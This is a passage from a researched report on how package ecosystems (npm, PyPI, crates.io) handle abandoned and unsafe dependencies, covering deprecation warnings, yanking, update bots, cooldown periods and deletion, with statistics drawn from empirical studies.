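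The project trait most strongly associated with removing an abandoned package within two years was governance maturity, a score based on whether a project has six files, such as a licence, contribution guidelines and a code of conduct. A project one standard deviation higher on this score had 43% higher odds of removing the package. Projects that changed their dependencies often were also more likely to remove it, and those whose other dependencies were out of date were less likely to. The files probably indicate maintainers who are careful about upkeep in general, since adding a code of conduct doesn't itself remove a dependency.

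Abandoned packages were removed faster when their maintainers had announced that they were stopping. The number of maintainers, the number of commits and the involvement of companies made no statistically significant difference. Neither did tools such as Dependabot, which propose updates automatically but had no comparable way of dealing with abandonment.

### How often abandonment goes undeclared

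Few inactive Rust libraries are declared deprecated. In *A Deep Dive into Deprecation Declarations in the Rust Package Ecosystem*, Shu, Fan and colleagues examined 40,636 libraries from crates.io that had code on GitHub and at least one current or past dependent. They called a library inactive if it had gone more than a year without a commit and the time since its last release was longer than any previous gap between releases. In January 2024, 13,289 libraries, about a third, met both conditions. Only 1,468 of these (11%) had been declared deprecated in any way, mostly by archiving the repository.

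At the time, 38,808 packages, or 29% of everything on crates.io, depended directly on an inactive library. The undeclared libraries had download counts similar to those of the declared ones, so users couldn't have assumed that the undeclared ones were more obscure.

A year of inactivity is a short threshold for calling a library abandoned. With a two-year threshold, 66% of the inactive libraries would still count as inactive, and with a three-year threshold, 42% would. Shu and colleagues checked a random sample of 374 inactive libraries 14 months later and found that 88% had had no commits since. Inactive libraries therefore tend to stay inactive, but some may be finished rather than abandoned, and this check can't tell the two apart. In *Weekend at Bernie's*, 12% of the 580 most heavily used Rust repositories were dead. The real abandonment rate for widely used libraries is probably closer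 to 12% than to a third.

Python appears to have the same problem. Shu and colleagues note that *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong et al., 2024) also found that few maintainers of inactive packages declare them deprecated.

### How much of this software is in use

Sonatype's 2026 report estimates that 5–15% of the components in company software are end-of-life, meaning their version no longer gets fixes. The estimate is based on component lists for more than 3,000 pieces of company software and includes indirect dependencies. End-of-life components include more than abandoned packages. Log4j 1.2, for example, is end-of-life, but Log4j itself has active maintainers, and users can move to a newer series, though that may take work. The report also counts about 81,000 end-of-life package versions with a known flaw and no patch, and estimates the true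 number at over 400,000 after adjusting for packages missing from its database. Sonatype produced these figures with HeroDevs, a company that makes its money from end-of-life software.

A much-quoted figure for npm is 2.1 billion downloads of deprecated packages a week. It comes from Aqua Security's *Deceptive Deprecation*, an analysis of the 50,000 most downloaded packages, and depends on a very broad definition. SC Media gives the number of packages at each step:

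| Definition of "deprecated" | Packages | Share of the 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Officially deprecated on npm | 4,100 | 8.2% |
| Or with an archived repository | 6,400 | 12.8% |
| Or with a repository that GitHub shows as unavailable | 7,500 | 15% |
| Or with no linked repository | 10,600 | 21.2% |

Every row also includes packages that merely depend directly on a deprecated one. The last step adds 3,100 packages because they have no link to their source code, which makes them hard to check but doesn't mean they are abandoned. The 2.1 billion downloads in the last row are about 2% of npm's traffic, since Sonatype's figures for 2025 imply about 93 billion npm downloads a week in 2024, the year Aqua's analysis became news.

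Aqua began its analysis after its researchers reported flaws to npm maintainers and some archived the repository instead of fixing the flaw, one of them on the same day. If nobody then publishes an advisory, security scanners have nothing to match, and users get no warning of the flaw.

### What decides whether developers act

Many developers don't know that a package they use is deprecated. Shu and colleagues surveyed 53 Rust developers who had published a release in the past year while still depending on a package that its maintainers had declared deprecated. Of these, 29 were unaware of the deprecation, which in every case was at least 337 days old. Another 12 lacked the time to replace the package, 10 saw no need, and 2 had no suitable alternative. Dependabot and Rust's own checking command, cargo audit, were little help because their databases listed only 4 and 85 deprecated Rust packages,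 respectively.

Those who do know don't treat every abandoned package alike. Miller, He and colleagues, in *Designing Abandabot*, interviewed 22 maintainers of JavaScript projects about specific dependencies, in order to design a tool that would warn only about abandonment that matters. Four considerations kept coming up:

- how deeply the package is built into the project's code
- whether a good replacement exists, or the developers could easily write one
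- how important the package's function is to the project
- how likely changes elsewhere are to break it

The last of these explains why some abandoned packages cause no trouble for years. A TypeScript plugin has to keep up with changes to the programming language, but left-pad, which adds characters to the start of text, could go unmaintained for a long time before anyone noticed. Maintainers disagreed more about importance. One said of an abandoned dependency, "I don't care if it is abandoned or not". Some didn't mind losing a testing tool because it never reaches their users, while for others testing was central to the project.

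In a follow-up survey of 124 maintainers, 73% found information on how deeply a package was integrated very or extremely useful for judging whether its abandonment mattered, and 72% said the same about information on alternatives. Both factors affect how hard a package is to replace. The abandoned packages that worry developers most are therefore also the ones they are least able to drop quickly.

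Most of the 149,707 repositories probably get parsejson through another package, since only 55 npm packages list it as a dependency. Their developers therefore have no call to parsejson in their own code to replace, although by these standards it should be easy to drop, as it does one simple thing and JavaScript has a built-in replacement.

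## What deprecation warnings and yanking do

On npm, the owner of an unsafe release can deprecate it, which makes the installer print a warning. On PyPI and crates.io, the owner can yank it, which makes installers skip it in most new projects. Yanking is much better than a warning at keeping new users away, and it probably also gets more of the active existing users to stop using the release. Neither affects copies that are already running, and yanking can break software that was never at risk.

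### What the installer does with a marked release

npm lets owners write whatever they like in a deprecation message and suggests pointing users to another version or package. Deprecating a whole package also removes it from the search results on npm's website. The message appears only during installation, so a developer who installed the release earlier learns nothing until the next installation. It appears for indirect dependencies too, but without showing which of the project's own dependencies brought the deprecated release in. According to *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems*, this regularly confuses developers.

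Deleting a bad release of a Python package stops people from getting it, but also breaks installation for every project that has pinned it. Stufft (2019), in *PEP 592*, proposed yanking as a way to withdraw a release without breaking those projects. Python's standard installer, pip, still installs a yanked release for a project that has pinned it, but prints a warning, with the owner's reason if there is one. adamj.eu's *How to Fix Pip “Yanked Version” Warnings* (2021) shows the warning for version 21.1.0 of the library attrs, which its owners yanked because it did not work on Python 3.4. The Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* justifies the exception for pinned versions by distinguishing a person choosing a version now from a computer carrying out an earlier choice. It also allows other installers to be stricter than pip and refuse all yanked releases.

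According to *cargo-yank(1)*, Rust's package manager, Cargo, will not use a yanked release in a new project, even if the project requires that exact version. If no other version fits, Cargo stops with an error. A project whose lockfile already names the release can still use it. The files stay on crates.io, and the owner can undo the yank.

| Situation | npm, deprecated release | PyPI, yanked release | Cargo, yanked release |
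|---|---|---|---|
| A new project accepts a range that contains other versions | Can install it, with a warning | Installs another version | Installs another version |
| A new project accepts a range that contains no other version | Installs it, with a warning | Fails | Fails |
| A new project pins the marked release | Installs it, with a warning | Installs it, with a warning | Fails |
| A lockfile already names the marked release | Installs it, with a warning | Installs it | Installs it |
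| A copy is already installed | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working |

If a project's version range includes the fixed version, yanking the vulnerable one usually changes nothing, because the installer would have picked the newer version anyway. Yanking matters mainly when the project's requirement excludes every fixed version. In Cargo, the build then fails until somebody edits the requirement. On PyPI, the same happens to projects that specify a range, but projects that pin the vulnerable release get only a warning, even though they are the most likely to be stuck on an old version.

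Suppose Hexo and Moment had been Rust packages in February 2016, when Hexo's range stopped just short of Moment 2.11.2, which fixed the flaw. If Moment's maintainers had yanked only 2.10.6, Cargo would have selected an older release in the range, probably with the same flaw. If they had yanked every release in the range, nobody without a lockfile could have built Hexo until its maintainers widened the range. It would have been better to publish the fix in the 2.10 series as well and then yank the other releases in the range. Rust recommends this, but it means extra work for the component's maintainers.

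The two registries give different advice on yanking a release because of a security flaw. PyPI lists a vulnerability as one of three good reasons to yank. Rust advises owners to yank only in exceptional circumstances, and for security flaws it generally prefers an advisory in RustSec, the database of known problems in Rust packages. It argues that a yank disrupts every project that depends on the release, including those that never use the faulty code. An advisory avoids this disruption but reaches only developers who check for advisories.

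### Why owners yank releases

A yanked release is not necessarily dangerous. *An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry* (Li, Cogo and Bezemer, 2022) examined all 48,823 packages on crates.io in October 2020. Owners had yanked 3.7% of all releases, up from 1.4% in 2014. They rarely reversed a yank; the history contains only 725 reversals, compared with 10,761 releases that were still yanked.

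Reasons for yanking could be identified for 249 packages. In 43% of these, the owner yanked a release because it contained a change that could break dependent software, although its version number indicated a compatible update. In 37%, the reason was a defect. Some defects were security flaws, but many were ordinary bugs. Other owners yanked a release because of its licence or because it existed only to reserve a name.

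Developers who run into a yanked release usually can't find out why it was yanked. Owners explained the yank in their change notes or on GitHub for only 5.3% of the packages with a yanked release, and Cargo gave them no way to attach a message. On npm, where a message is part of the process, 64% of messages include a reason. When npm owners deprecate a particular release rather than the whole package, the reason is a defect in 63% of cases, so these warnings deserve more attention than the many that only announce the end of a package.

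### Warnings and full yanks among Rust libraries

Shu and colleagues compared what happened to Rust libraries after two kinds of deprecation. The owners of 1,019 libraries had issued a warning, for example by archiving the repository on GitHub or adding a notice to the README file. The owners of another 197 had yanked every release, the closest thing Cargo has to withdrawing a whole package. All the deprecations happened at least six months before the data ended in January 2024. For each library, the researchers listed the packages whose newest release depended on it at the time of the deprecation, and checked which still did in January 2024.

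| | After a warning | After a full yank |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | 1,019 | 197 |
| Direct dependents at the time | 7,432 | 242 |
| Of these, published another release later | 2,300 | 29 |
| Of these, dropped the library | 1,405 | 29 |
| Kept the library | 6,027 | 213 |
| New dependents since | 1,783 | 0 |
| Direct dependents in January 2024 | 7,810 | 213 |

The last row adds the new dependents to those that kept the library. Packages that depend on several of the libraries count several times.

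After the warnings, more dependents arrived than left, so the deprecated libraries ended up with 5% more dependents than before. Among the dependents that published another release, 61% dropped the library and 39% kept it. (A summary box in the paper has these two figures the wrong way round.)

After the full yanks, all 29 dependents that published again had dropped the yanked library, and no new dependents had appeared. The researchers read the commit histories and found that each of the 29 had replaced the library with something else. For instance, the developers of echonet-lite switched from bare-io to core2 and gave the yank as their reason.

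These figures make yanking look more effective than it is, because the study counts a dependent as active only if it published a release after the deprecation, and publishing a release is also the only way to drop a library. After a warning, a maintainer can publish new releases with the old library for years, and the study counts the package as having stayed. After a full yank, a maintainer who hasn't replaced the library will probably run into failed builds before publishing anything. If the maintainer puts the work off or gives up, the package counts as inactive and is left out of the comparison. Some of the 213 silent dependents may be such cases. The absence of new dependents is also less significant than it seems, since Cargo's rules allow almost none.

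The sample of 29 dependents is also small. If they decided independently of one another, the fact that none stayed after a yank is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 10% of active dependents staying. That is well below the 39% that stayed after a warning, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two groups of libraries also differed, with an average of 1.2 dependents for each fully yanked library and 7.3 for each library with a warning. Li and colleagues found that 60% of the fully yanked packages on crates.io had only ever had one release. Nobody knows what would happen if the owner of a popular library yanked all of it.

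Yanking does slightly worse than a warning when all dependents are counted. Only 12% of the dependents of fully yanked libraries dropped them, compared with 19% after a warning, because more dependents in the yanked group never published again (88%, compared with 69% after a warning). Both values of the dormant share *d* in the formula are above one half, so neither group would ever reach a half-life, however quickly the active packages dropped the library.

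A package that still lists a yanked library in its published requirements isn't necessarily still in use, though. Anyone who tries to build it afresh without a lockfile gets an error. The 213 cases come from 164 packages, and the 93 packages that depend directly on those run into the same error. A deprecation warning doesn't cause an error. Of the packages that still depended on a library with a warning, 954 had published a release in the past year, and 4,691 others depended directly on those 954. The developers of the 4,691 see a well-maintained dependency and have no obvious reason to check what it depends on.

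Shu and colleagues found that 28 of the libraries with deprecation warnings had unresolved entries in OSV, a public database of security vulnerabilities. The two with critical flaws, failure and bigint, still had 1,906 direct dependents.

### Whether warnings make users leave

The warnings may not have caused the 1,405 departures that followed them. Packages drop dependencies all the time, and a library close to its end probably loses users even without a warning. Three studies estimate the effect of a notice alone, and their results differ.

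The Rust study compares the same 1,056 libraries before and after the notice. In the two months before, 233 dependents dropped one of these libraries, and in the two months after, 280 did. That is 20% more, but a difference this large would be common even if the notices had no effect (p = 0.74). Windows of four and six months gave similar results.

This is weak evidence of an effect, but it is not good evidence against one either. The researchers compared each library with itself but used a test meant for two separate groups. A paired test could have detected a smaller change. Six months is also short. The npm projects that Miller and colleagues followed took more than a year on average to remove an abandoned package, so much of a slow response would come after the six months ended.

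Miller and colleagues themselves found a clear difference. They compared npm packages whose maintainers had announced that they were stopping with packages that had simply gone quiet. At any given time, a project that still used an announced package was 58% more likely to remove it than one that still used a silent package (a hazard ratio of 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 1.98). If *S* is the share of projects that still use the package after a given time, then

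$$S_{\text{announced}} = S_{\text{silent}}^{\,1.58}$$

If 15% of projects would remove a package within some period without an announcement, about 23% would remove it with one (1 − 0.85^1.58 ≈ 0.23). The announcement would be worthwhile, but more than three quarters of the projects would still be using the package.

Even this estimate is probably too high. The measured time starts on the day of the notice for an announced package, but at the last commit for a silent one. Users of a silent package need months to notice that anything is wrong, and those months count as time in which they failed to act. An announced package may have been quiet for a long time before the notice, so some of its users may already have been looking for a replacement. The model adjusts for traits of the dependent projects, such as their age and number of commits, but not for how hard each abandoned package is to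 replace. Maintainers who write a notice may also be more likely to recommend an alternative.

For PyPI, *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* compares packages that had announced their deprecation with inactive packages that had not. The researchers matched each of 369 announced packages with up to five others that shared a dependency with it and had a similar number of GitHub stars. After adjusting for age, number of releases and other traits, they found that announcing deprecation was associated with 1.15 fewer dependents.

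The researchers conclude that announcements deter both new and existing users, but they measure the dependents a package gained minus those it lost, so the same result could come from fewer new dependents, more losses or both. As the paper defines it, the measure also isn't limited to changes after the announcement. The same pattern would appear if a maintainer saw users leave and then announced the end of the package.

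A deprecation notice therefore probably prompts a few existing users to leave, though how many depends on the users. Most of them never see the notice. In the PyPI study, two thirds of 106 surveyed developers did not know that they were using a deprecated package, although its maintainers had announced the deprecation at least six months earlier. More than two thirds rarely or never checked whether their dependencies were still maintained. Most of the 41 Rust developers who had ever discovered that a library was deprecated found out by visiting its page; 27 mentioned crates.io and 21 mentioned a site such as GitHub. Almost 90% of the PyPI users wanted to be notified, preferably by a warning during installation or by e-mail.

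Notices may work better on people who have not yet chosen a library, since they are more likely to read its page. In the Rust data, the number of new dependents fell by 31%, from 740 in the four months before the notice to 514 in the four months after. The fall is statistically significant, but Shu and colleagues call the effect negligible because their measure of size, Cliff's delta, compares individual libraries instead of totals. It is the chance that a random library's figure from before the notice is higher than a random one from after it, minus the chance of the reverse. Most of the libraries probably gained no dependents in either period, and these ties keep the result close to zero (0.054 on a scale from −1 to 1).

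The study does not establish that the notices caused the 31% drop, because it has no comparison group of libraries without a notice. New dependents also kept declining over the following months, as they would for any library that was losing popularity. If the notices did cause the drop, the effect would be large enough to matter in practice. The Rust data do show that a notice on a web page is a weak barrier, since libraries with notices still gained 1,783 new dependents.

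### Warnings during installation

None of these three studies measures the effect of npm's own warning, which users see without visiting a page. Miller and colleagues left it out, partly because npm doesn't record when an owner deprecated a package. The best evidence on it comes from *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems*, which covers all of npm in May 2019.

At that time, owners had deprecated 3.2% of all releases, and 27% of the packages with dependencies directly used at least one deprecated release in their newest version. To check indirect dependencies, the researchers installed a random sample of 16,641 packages and found that 54% indirectly depended on a deprecated release. About 60% of the sample depended on one directly or indirectly, and installing any of these packages would have printed at least one warning. Developers who see such warnings with most packages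 they install may well stop reading them.

Half of all direct uses involved 40 releases. Every one had a message naming a replacement, and all 40 had probably been deprecated for at least six months. The researchers followed the packages that were using one of these releases when it was deprecated.

| Replacement named in the message | Never seen to switch | Half of the switches took less than | Slowest switch |
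|---|---|---|---|
| A newer release of the same package | 59% | 22 days | Under 285 days |
| A different package | More than 94% | 315 days | Up to 877 days |

The third and fourth columns cover only the packages that switched. Most packages in both rows had not switched by the end of the study, so 22 days is not the time it took half of all packages to switch.

Users in both rows got the same kind of warning, so the warning can't explain why so many more of them switched in the first row. The difference in effort is a better explanation. Upgrading react-dom, a library for building web pages, to a slightly newer release often takes no effort, because a floating version range picks up the new release automatically. Some of the switches in the first row probably happened without anyone reading the warning. But a developer has to make a decision and edit the project to replace babel-preset-es2015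 with babel-preset-env.

The figure of more than 94% overstates how many kept the old package. The researchers counted a switch only if a project adopted the replacement named in the message, so the figure includes projects that chose another alternative or dropped the function altogether. It also includes dormant packages. Because npm does not record when packages are deprecated, the researchers had to estimate each date, often using that of the package's last release. If a package was deprecated later than estimated, its users had less time to react than the researchers assumed.

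The study has no comparison group of similar releases without a warning, so it can't show how many people switched because of the warning. It does show that most users of a popular release can stay on it for well over a year, even when every installation prints a warning that names a replacement.

### What yanking breaks

When an owner yanks every version of a package that a dependent accepts, the dependent can no longer be built without a lockfile, and neither can anything that needs it. Li and colleagues found that 4,158 releases on crates.io, or 1.4% of all releases, had dependencies that no longer resolved. Of these, 2,266 depended directly on a package with no available version that met their requirements, and the other 1,892 depended on a package that was itself broken in this way.

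The cryptography library ring caused 39% of the damage. The owner yanked its old releases because they were no longer supported, though they had no known vulnerabilities. This broke version 0.11.0 of rustls, a library for encrypted connections, which in turn broke hyper-rustls and two more packages further along the dependency chain. The maintainers of clap, a library for reading command-line options, yanked 91 of its 211 releases, many of them because of one faulty definition. This broke 353 releases of 85 other packages.

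These disruptions are small compared with the size of the registry, and many of the broken releases were old ones that people had good reason to leave. When a component is unsafe, a failed build can even be desirable, because it forces developers to make a decision they could put off if they only got a warning. In the case of ring, though, developers had to repair their builds, and the repairs didn't protect them from a known flaw. Li and colleagues suggest that registries let owners choose between a warning and a forced withdrawal, and tell owners beforehand how many packages a withdrawal would break.

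Li and colleagues also report that 46% of Rust packages "directly adopted" at least one yanked release, and compare this with the 27% of npm packages that used a deprecated one. But the Rust figure counts every package whose requirements a yanked release would satisfy. For example, a project that accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to 2.0.0 counts if the owner has yanked 1.2.3, even if Cargo installs 1.9.0. The npm figure counts only packages for which the installer would have chosen a deprecated release. So the 46% figure is weak evidence of how many people use yanked releases, and the comparison doesn't show that Rust developers are more careless.

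Neither figure covers the programs that people run. Developers of a Rust library usually publish it without the lockfile, so a yank affects the next person who builds something with it. Application developers usually keep the lockfile with the code, so Cargo keeps using the yanked release. At the time of the study, it did so without a warning.

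## Automatic updates, deletion and registry rules

After a warning or a yank, users still have to replace the unsafe version themselves. Automatic updates replace it for them, and bring fixes to most active users within days or weeks. They can deliver a malicious release just as quickly, so package managers have recently begun to let users delay installing new releases for a few days. Deleting a version stops all new downloads from the registry, but registries use deletion mainly for malware.

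### Pinned and floating requirements

The simplest way to get a fix automatically is a floating requirement whose range includes it. In the study with the Hexo example, Rahman and colleagues examined 163,207 packages from npm, PyPI and Cargo that were at least two years old and had published a release in the past two years. About 14% of them had a vulnerable dependency. The table compares how often developers use each kind of requirement with that kind's share of the time packages spent on vulnerable versions.

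| What the requirement accepts | npm, all requirements | npm, vulnerable time | PyPI, all requirements | PyPI, vulnerable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exact version (a pin) | 30% | 38% | 29% | 66% |
| Later patch releases | 2% | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Later minor and patch releases | 67% | 56% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any later release | 0.8% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| A range with fixed limits | 0.2% | 0.1% | 29% | 23% |

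On npm, ranges that accept minor releases account for most of the vulnerable time, but only because most requirements use them. Relative to their number, they account for less vulnerable time than pins. In Cargo, they make up 95% of requirements and 99% of vulnerable time, so there are few other requirements to compare them with.

The authors also fitted a Cox model, a standard method for comparing how quickly something happens in different groups. The hazard is the rate at which dependencies that are not yet vulnerable become vulnerable. If pinned dependencies have the hazard $h_0(t)$ at time *t*, the model gives each other kind of requirement

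$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta}$$

The factor $e^{\beta}$ is the hazard ratio. The model assumes that this ratio stays constant over time, but makes no assumption about how the hazard of pinned dependencies changes. The model's data cover 16,094 dependencies of the 1,000 highest-scoring packages in each registry, not all 163,207 packages.

| What the requirement accepts | Hazard ratio for becoming outdated | Hazard ratio for becoming vulnerable |
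|---|---|---|
| One exact version | 1 | 1 |
| Later patch releases | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Later minor and patch releases | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Any later release | 0.01 | No estimate, because none became vulnerable |
| A range with fixed limits | 0.62 | 2.69 |

At any given time, then, a dependency that accepts minor releases is 43% less likely to become vulnerable than a pinned one. (The paper's conclusion calls this kind the most likely to become vulnerable, but its abstract and its table have it as the least likely.)

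The ratio of 1.48 for patch ranges probably reflects which packages use them rather than the effect of the ranges themselves. A patch range accepts everything that a pin to its lowest version accepts, plus later fixes, so loosening a pin should rarely make things worse. The model has no variables for the registry or the package, and fixed ranges are almost confined to PyPI while minor ranges are almost confined to npm and Cargo. The model also measures how often dependencies become vulnerable, not how long they stay vulnerable. The shares of vulnerable time are more informative about length of use, and they are high for pins in both npm and PyPI.

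A project that accepts a wide range of versions can still miss a fix if the maintainers patch only their newest major version. All versions of the npm package dset up to 3.1.1 had a flaw that was fixed only in 3.1.2, so a project that accepts only 2.x versions will never receive the fix. Rahman and colleagues found 1,553 packages with flaws that spanned several major versions but were fixed in only one.

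They also report that automatic adoption of fixes is rare. Of about 23,400 recorded moves from a vulnerable version to a fixed one, only 51 happened without a new release of the dependent package. But the number is low largely because they count a dependency as vulnerable only once a fix exists. A version range that includes the fix switches to it at that same moment, so the count omits the most successful automatic updates.

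### Update bots

When a requirement or lockfile prevents a project from installing a fixed version of a dependency, a bot can propose the necessary edit. GitHub's Dependabot checks a project's dependencies against a database of advisories. If it finds a vulnerable dependency, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that updates the dependency to the lowest safe version if a maintainer merges it.

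Mohayeji and colleagues followed 4,195 of these security updates in 978 JavaScript projects. Maintainers merged 57% of them and never reversed one. The updates covered 4,978 vulnerabilities:

| What happened to the vulnerability | Share | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer merged the bot's update | 53% | Half within a day, three quarters within 11 days |
| A developer fixed it by hand | 30% | 18% within a day, half took at least a month and a half |
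| Nobody fixed it | 16% | |

Projects dealt with most of the vulnerabilities within two weeks, but an estimated 18% remained after a year. Low-severity vulnerabilities were 2.3 times as likely as critical ones to last that long.

The bot can't explain the whole difference between these two weeks and the 14 months that half of npm's dependents needed in the study by Decan and colleagues. All 978 projects in the Dependabot study had at least one commit in every month, so none were dormant. The two weeks are also counted from when Dependabot opened its pull request, which may be long after the fix came out. Manual fixes were slower, but developers probably fixed the harder cases by hand, so those times don't show how long fixes would take without a bot. The data are also old. *Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates*, an earlier version of the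 study by Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, gives the period as June 2019 to May 2020.

Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) found that projects with automated pull requests made ordinary dependency updates 1.6 times as often as projects without any notification tool, but merged only about a third of the pull requests (cited in Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*).

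Most maintainers who turned down a security update gave no reason. Of the 213 cases where Mohayeji and colleagues found an explanation, 28% concerned compatibility, mostly a fear that the update would break something. Another 18% concerned how the project used the dependency, mainly that the project didn't use it at all. In 11 cases, developers had deleted their lockfiles to stop the alerts.

### Programs that update themselves

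People's own computers show how far automatic updates can go when nobody has to approve them. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues used data from 8.4 million Windows computers with Symantec's security software to follow 1,593 vulnerabilities disclosed between 2008 and 2012 in ten programs. They grouped together flaws fixed by the same patch. Among the 78% of patches that reached half of the vulnerable computers, the median time to do so was 45 days.

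| Program | Versions that updated automatically | Median time to reach half of the computers | Patches that reached 90% | Median time for those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 100% | 15 days | 93% | 246 days |
| Firefox | 3% | 36 days | 39% | 179 days |
| Word | 37% | 79 days | 50% | 799 days |
| Adobe Reader | 12% | 188 days | 13% | 219 days |
| Flash Player | 15% | 247 days | 5% | 689 days |
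| Wireshark | 0% | Never | 0% | Never |

Several programs introduced silent updates during the study, and these shortened the median time for patches to reach half of the computers by roughly a quarter to a third. The median was 62 days for versions of Reader with silent updates and 97 days for those without. For Flash Player it was 107 and 158 days, and for Firefox 20 and 26. Chrome was the only program whose patches regularly reached 90% of computers. The gap between Chrome and Flash Player suggests a much larger effect, but Chrome differs from the other programs in many ways besides its updates.

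Even with automatic updates, some copies of Chrome went unpatched for more than a year. If the unpatched share had kept halving every 15 days, as it did in the first 15, 90% of copies would have had the patch after about 50 days (15 × log₂ 10). Reaching 90% actually took 246 days, and reaching 95% took 447. An earlier study that counted only browsers visiting websites found 97% of Chrome copies on the new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to copies that are installed but rarely used. These are less exposed than a browser in daily use, but an attacker can sometimes get a user to open one.

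Some of the old code was part of other programs. Half of the computers had Flash both as a browser plug-in and as part of Adobe Air, which runs web applications on the desktop. Updating the plug-in did not update the copy in Air, though the owner had good reason to think the problem was solved.

### When the update is the attack

In September 2025 an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up a password and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these packages together get more than two billion downloads a week, and the malicious versions were available for about two hours.

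In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated pinning as a defence against malicious releases, using 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub. They reconstructed each project's full set of dependencies at five points over a year, once with its real requirements and once with every direct dependency pinned. They then counted the floating requirements anywhere in the set, since a malicious release could arrive through any of them.

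Pinning hardly changed the average, which went from 432 floating requirements to 428. A typical project has far more indirect dependencies than direct ones, and it has no say in what those accept. The effect also depends on the size of the project. If *F* is the number of floating requirements and *N* the total number of dependencies, the authors estimate that pinning changes ln(*F* + 1) by

$$-0.519 + 0.084 \ln N$$

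Pinning reduces floating requirements by about 23% in a project with 20 dependencies and by about 9% in one with 150. The reduction falls to zero at 498 dependencies, and at 2,000 pinning increases floating requirements by about 13%. A quarter of the GitHub projects had more than 498 dependencies.

Pinning can add floating requirements because of how npm avoids duplicates. If two packages need the same library and one version suits both, npm installs it once. A pin can make this impossible, so npm installs a second version, which may bring in more dependencies. The count includes two requirements for the same library as two routes for an attacker, who would need to take over only one package, so it probably exaggerates the harm. It is better evidence that pinning direct dependencies does little for large projects than that it makes them less safe.

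The downside of pinning is clearer, as the average number of vulnerable dependencies rose from 2.1 to 2.7 in the simulation. This increase is also somewhat exaggerated, because the simulation pinned each dependency to the lowest version its range allowed and assumed that nobody updated anything for a year.

For applications, He and colleagues recommend a lockfile instead, which locks the versions of indirect dependencies too. Only 44% of the GitHub projects had one in their repository. But a lockfile also keeps out updates that fix problems, and a library can't pass its lockfile on to the projects that use it.

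The same paper also simulates a defence in which a few maintainers protect everyone. Without any defence, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential npm packages would affect 1.9% of all npm downloads on average. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and checked every update, that figure would fall by 30%. It would fall by 76% if npm also let them pin their indirect dependencies for their users. Both reductions are upper limits, because the simulation assumes that these maintainers review each release immediately and never miss an attack.

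### Waiting periods for new releases

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, is a compromise between pinning and floating. The installer still takes new releases automatically, but ignores any less than, say, seven days old. This protects users only if somebody else discovers the malware during the wait.

The survey *package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists how quickly package managers adopted waiting periods. Among the JavaScript installers, pnpm and Yarn added one in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. Python's uv accepted a period such as "one week" from December 2025, and pip followed in 2026. Ruby's Bundler has had the option since June. Cargo's version was still experimental in August, and the survey found no discussion of the option for Maven or Gradle, the main Java tools.

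Most of these tools leave the setting to the user. npm has no waiting period unless the user sets one, while pnpm has had a default of one day since version 11, according to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*. Dependabot now waits three days before it proposes an ordinary update, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced in July. This default will probably matter more than the optional waiting period did. In April 2026, ten months after Dependabot first offered that option, Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories with the bot had used it, and most of those chose seven days.

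Three estimates provide some evidence on how long the wait should be. William Woodruff, who argued for the idea in November 2025, found that the malicious release was available for less than a week in eight of the ten attacks he examined. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says a one-day wait would have blocked every attack on its own list. In a conference talk, Tassio (2026) recommended eight days, based on how long people took to detect malware recorded in GitHub's advisory database. All three estimates leave out undetected attacks, and they concern what a wait could have prevented. Nobody has yet measured whether projects with a waiting period suffer fewer attacks, and Tanaka and colleagues describe the effects of Dependabot's waiting period as unknown.

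A fix is also a new release, so a waiting period delays it unless the tool makes an exception. For example, the fix for next-auth came out on August 1, two days before the advisory. A project with a suitable version range and no lockfile would normally get the fix the first time it installed packages after the release. With a seven-day wait, it would get the fix on August 8, five days after attackers could read about the flaw. Attackers often exploited the severe flaws that Rapid7 tracked sooner than that.

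Dependabot avoids this delay by proposing security updates immediately, and it switches off the waiting period in pnpm and Yarn for those updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the version in a project's lockfile has an advisory. With Bundler, the developer has to know about the fix and set the wait to zero for that installation. Maintainers often publish a fix before its advisory, and until the advisory appears, tools that rely on it treat the fix like any other release.

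A week's delay adds little to the months that projects updating by hand already take. It mainly affects projects that would otherwise have received the fix within hours.

### Deletion and quarantine

The tiny package left-pad is the best-known example of the damage that deletion can do. Its owner removed it from npm in March 2016 after a dispute over the name of another package. Thousands of projects, most of whose developers did not know they depended on left-pad, failed to build until npm restored it about two hours later.

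npm has restricted deletion by owners ever since. An owner can remove a new package within 72 hours if no other package on npm depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The owner of a popular package with a dangerous flaw therefore can't simply delete it, and has to rely on a deprecation warning and a new release.

Registry staff can still remove a package, and they do so for malware. Since 2024, PyPI staff have been able to quarantine a suspicious project first. The files stay in place, but installers can't find them and the owner can't change the project. Staff can lift the quarantine if the suspicion proves wrong, which makes it easier to act before they are certain.

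A standard that the Python community adopted in 2025 lets a registry mark a whole project as active, archived, deprecated or quarantined in a form that installers can read. Only quarantine prevents installation. The other labels could give scanners and bots the information about abandonment that they have lacked, but nobody seems to have measured yet whether the labels lead anyone to stop using a project.

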